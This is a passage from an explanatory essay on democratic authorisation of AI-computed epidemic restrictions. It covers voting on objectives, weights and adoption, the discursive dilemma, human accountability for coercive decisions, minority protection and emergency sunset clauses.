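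Each side seems right about different cases, even if the same software is used in both. A health minister who already has lawful power to close stations has no obvious need for a new vote if she uses a program much as she would use an epidemiologist's report. But if she signs whatever the program recommends, the people who wrote its reward function gain a power over travellers that the original law did not give them.

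*Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* argues that outside democratic control is not enough, because AI also influences the democratic process. For example, if legislators get forecasts only from the ministry's simulator, they cannot easily question its recommendations. They could also commission forecasts from independent modellers, which would be much cheaper than consulting the whole population.

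### Five points at which people could decide

A computed restriction depends on a series of choices, and the public or its representatives could make any of them.

| Decision | Example of a question to vote on | What the vote does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Should lost schooling count as well as deaths and lost income? | How much each counts |
| Weights | How much income should we give up to save a life? | Which measures will follow |
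| Choice among efficient policies | Which available balance of illness and lost contact do we prefer? | Whether the designers left out a better option |
| Adoption | May the ministry enforce this restriction? | Whether it will still be right next month |
| Review and repeal | Should the restriction continue? | How to make up for harm already done |

Most experiments in public participation concern the objective and the weights. Researchers have asked people which considerations should guide an algorithm that matches donations to charities, then combined their answers with a voting rule. In 2023, OpenAI funded teams to try out democratic methods for deciding how its models should behave, and Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Such exercises can help designers find concerns they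 overlooked. But OpenAI and Anthropic kept the power to decide what to do with the results, so the participants advised the companies without authorising their decisions.

Voting on the weights has another problem. In the earlier winter example, a lockdown saves 80 lives and costs residents €400 million. Suppose three legislators hold one vote on the value of a life and another on whether income losses should count double because they fall on poor households.

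| Legislator | Value of a life | Income losses count | Better option by these values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | €7 million | Once | Lockdown |
| Ben | €7 million | Double | Stay open |
| Carla | €3 million | Once | Stay open |

Two of the three legislators choose €7 million, and two want losses to count once. A program that uses these majority values will recommend a lockdown, although two of the three oppose it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Voters may reject the policy that their chosen weights produce, so approving the weights cannot replace approving the restriction.

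Letting people choose among efficient policies, meaning those that no alternative beats on every goal, avoids this problem because people can see what each policy is likely to do. But whoever sets the options and the voting order still has considerable power. In the earlier example of three regions, majorities preferred staying open to partial closure, partial closure to lockdown, and lockdown to staying open. If the chair first puts staying open against partial closure, and then the winner against lockdown, lockdown wins. She can make either of the other options win by starting with a different pair. Legislators therefore need to be able to add options and change the order.

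Votes to adopt or repeal a policy matter most for legitimacy because they govern the use of force. A vote on the objective authorises engineers to search for a policy, but it does not authorise the police to turn people away from stations. A parliament that can reject or end a restriction can also protect people from a badly chosen reward function. But it has little real choice if it receives a single recommendation on Sunday night and has to vote by Monday morning. Earlier decisions, such as the one on the objective, help to give parliament a real choice when it votes on adoption or repeal.

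### Can parliament approve a policy in advance?

A parliament could vote once for an entire policy and let the program impose each closure automatically. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue against delegating such decisions in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*. They hold that when a government uses coercive power or affects fundamental rights, a human must take part in making the decision. Someone must bear responsibility for it, and the public must be able to punish, remove or overrule that person. This argument does not depend on people making better decisions than programs. Having a second program check the first would not meet the requirement, because the second program cannot bear responsibility either.

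The natural objection is that the legislators who approved the policy are responsible for it. Speed limits, for example, apply every day without a minister approving each case. Engin and colleagues answer that the decisions they have in mind involve circumstances nobody could fully specify beforehand.

How much legitimacy a vote gives depends on the policy. If parliament enacts a rule that closes stations whenever hospitals have more than 100 Covid-19 patients, legislators know what they are approving and voters know whom to blame. A neural network may respond to a new variant in ways that none of them expected, so it is much less clear that they have approved the resulting closure. A minister should then have to decide on each closure and defend it. She would also need the time and information to refuse the program's advice, since otherwise her signature would add little legitimacy.

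### What protects those who lose

Three poorer players can always outvote one richer player in the DeepMind game. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority", but think it less serious in their setting because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. But in a lockdown, a majority of office workers who can stay at home on full pay could outvote a minority of street traders who cannot.

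The voting formula shows that maximising votes does almost nothing to limit such a minority's losses once its members are very unlikely to vote for a rule. A simulated player whose loss under a rule is worth three rounds' coins has only a 1.5% chance of voting for it. Taking still more from her can lower the expected vote count by at most 0.015, while giving the money to undecided voters can raise it by much more.

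The richer player had some protection in the game because she could stop contributing. The program trained on purely self-interested players learned to pay mostly the poorer ones. When real people played under its rule, the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone earned less. People confined to one district rarely have this leverage over the rest of the country.

Koster and colleagues suggest changing what the program maximises so that it protects minorities, as the law often does. This would help, but a penalty in a reward function is weaker than a legal right. Enough votes from other people can outweigh the penalty, and the person harmed cannot enforce it. If she had a legal right, the majority could not override it by an ordinary vote, and she could ask a court to enforce it. Where losses are financial, compensation can also protect people without giving each of them a veto.

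Being outvoted is easier to accept when you have a fair chance of winning next time. If the same district loses every vote on closures, its residents benefit little from having equal votes. Engin and colleagues point out that many small, individually defensible decisions can add up to a serious disadvantage for one group. A government should therefore record which districts its restrictions have burdened and require parliament to consider that record before renewing the restrictions.

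Some people affected by a policy cannot vote on it. In Hu and colleagues' simulation, four regions could vote to shut out travellers from the fifth, where the outbreak began. If the fifth region had a vote, it would lose four to one. Without one, the other four would be deciding for people they are not accountable to. Foreign travellers and children are in a similar position. Courts can protect people who cannot vote if the law gives them rights as human beings and not just as citizens.

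It may also be unclear which parliament should decide. Engin and colleagues note that Scotland and Wales run their own health services, while the UK Parliament controls data protection and the regulation of medical devices, including AI systems that those services use. They argue that authority over a system must come from the level of government with a democratic mandate for the area in which the system operates. A national majority for a lockdown program would not be enough if a regional parliament were responsible for public health.

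### When there is no time to vote

If cases are doubling every three days and closing the stations tonight would save many lives, ministers may have to act before anyone can vote. They still need a vote afterwards. The Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which ministers used to impose England's first Covid-19 lockdown, lets them make urgent regulations immediately. The regulations lapse after 28 days, not counting long recesses, unless both houses of Parliament approve them.

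Such a time limit is better than a right to repeal because the restriction ends unless its supporters can defend it again. An emergency is also a poor reason to suspend courts or elections, since people need them most when a government is using unusual powers. Before an outbreak, a parliament could debate the objective, set limits on what a program may recommend, and study how the program would have behaved in past epidemics.

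Engin and colleagues warn that governments can adopt technology in ways that later publics cannot easily reverse. If a ministry dismissed its epidemiologists and relied on a supplier's program, a vote to stop using the program would be almost worthless. A ministry therefore needs to keep enough staff and data to manage without the program.

Regular votes also affect which policy is optimal, because a long-term plan may work badly if parliament ends it early. Designers can include this possibility in the model. In the earlier example of the ministry that decides every Monday whether to restrict travel, the expected total starting from a week of high infections is −51.8 under the optimal policy and −67.3 if the ministry never restricts travel. If parliament allows one week of restriction and then forbids any more, the total is −63.1. The first week of restriction therefore improves the expected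 total even if parliament refuses to renew it. This makes it easier to defend as an emergency measure than a restriction that helps only after months of compliance.
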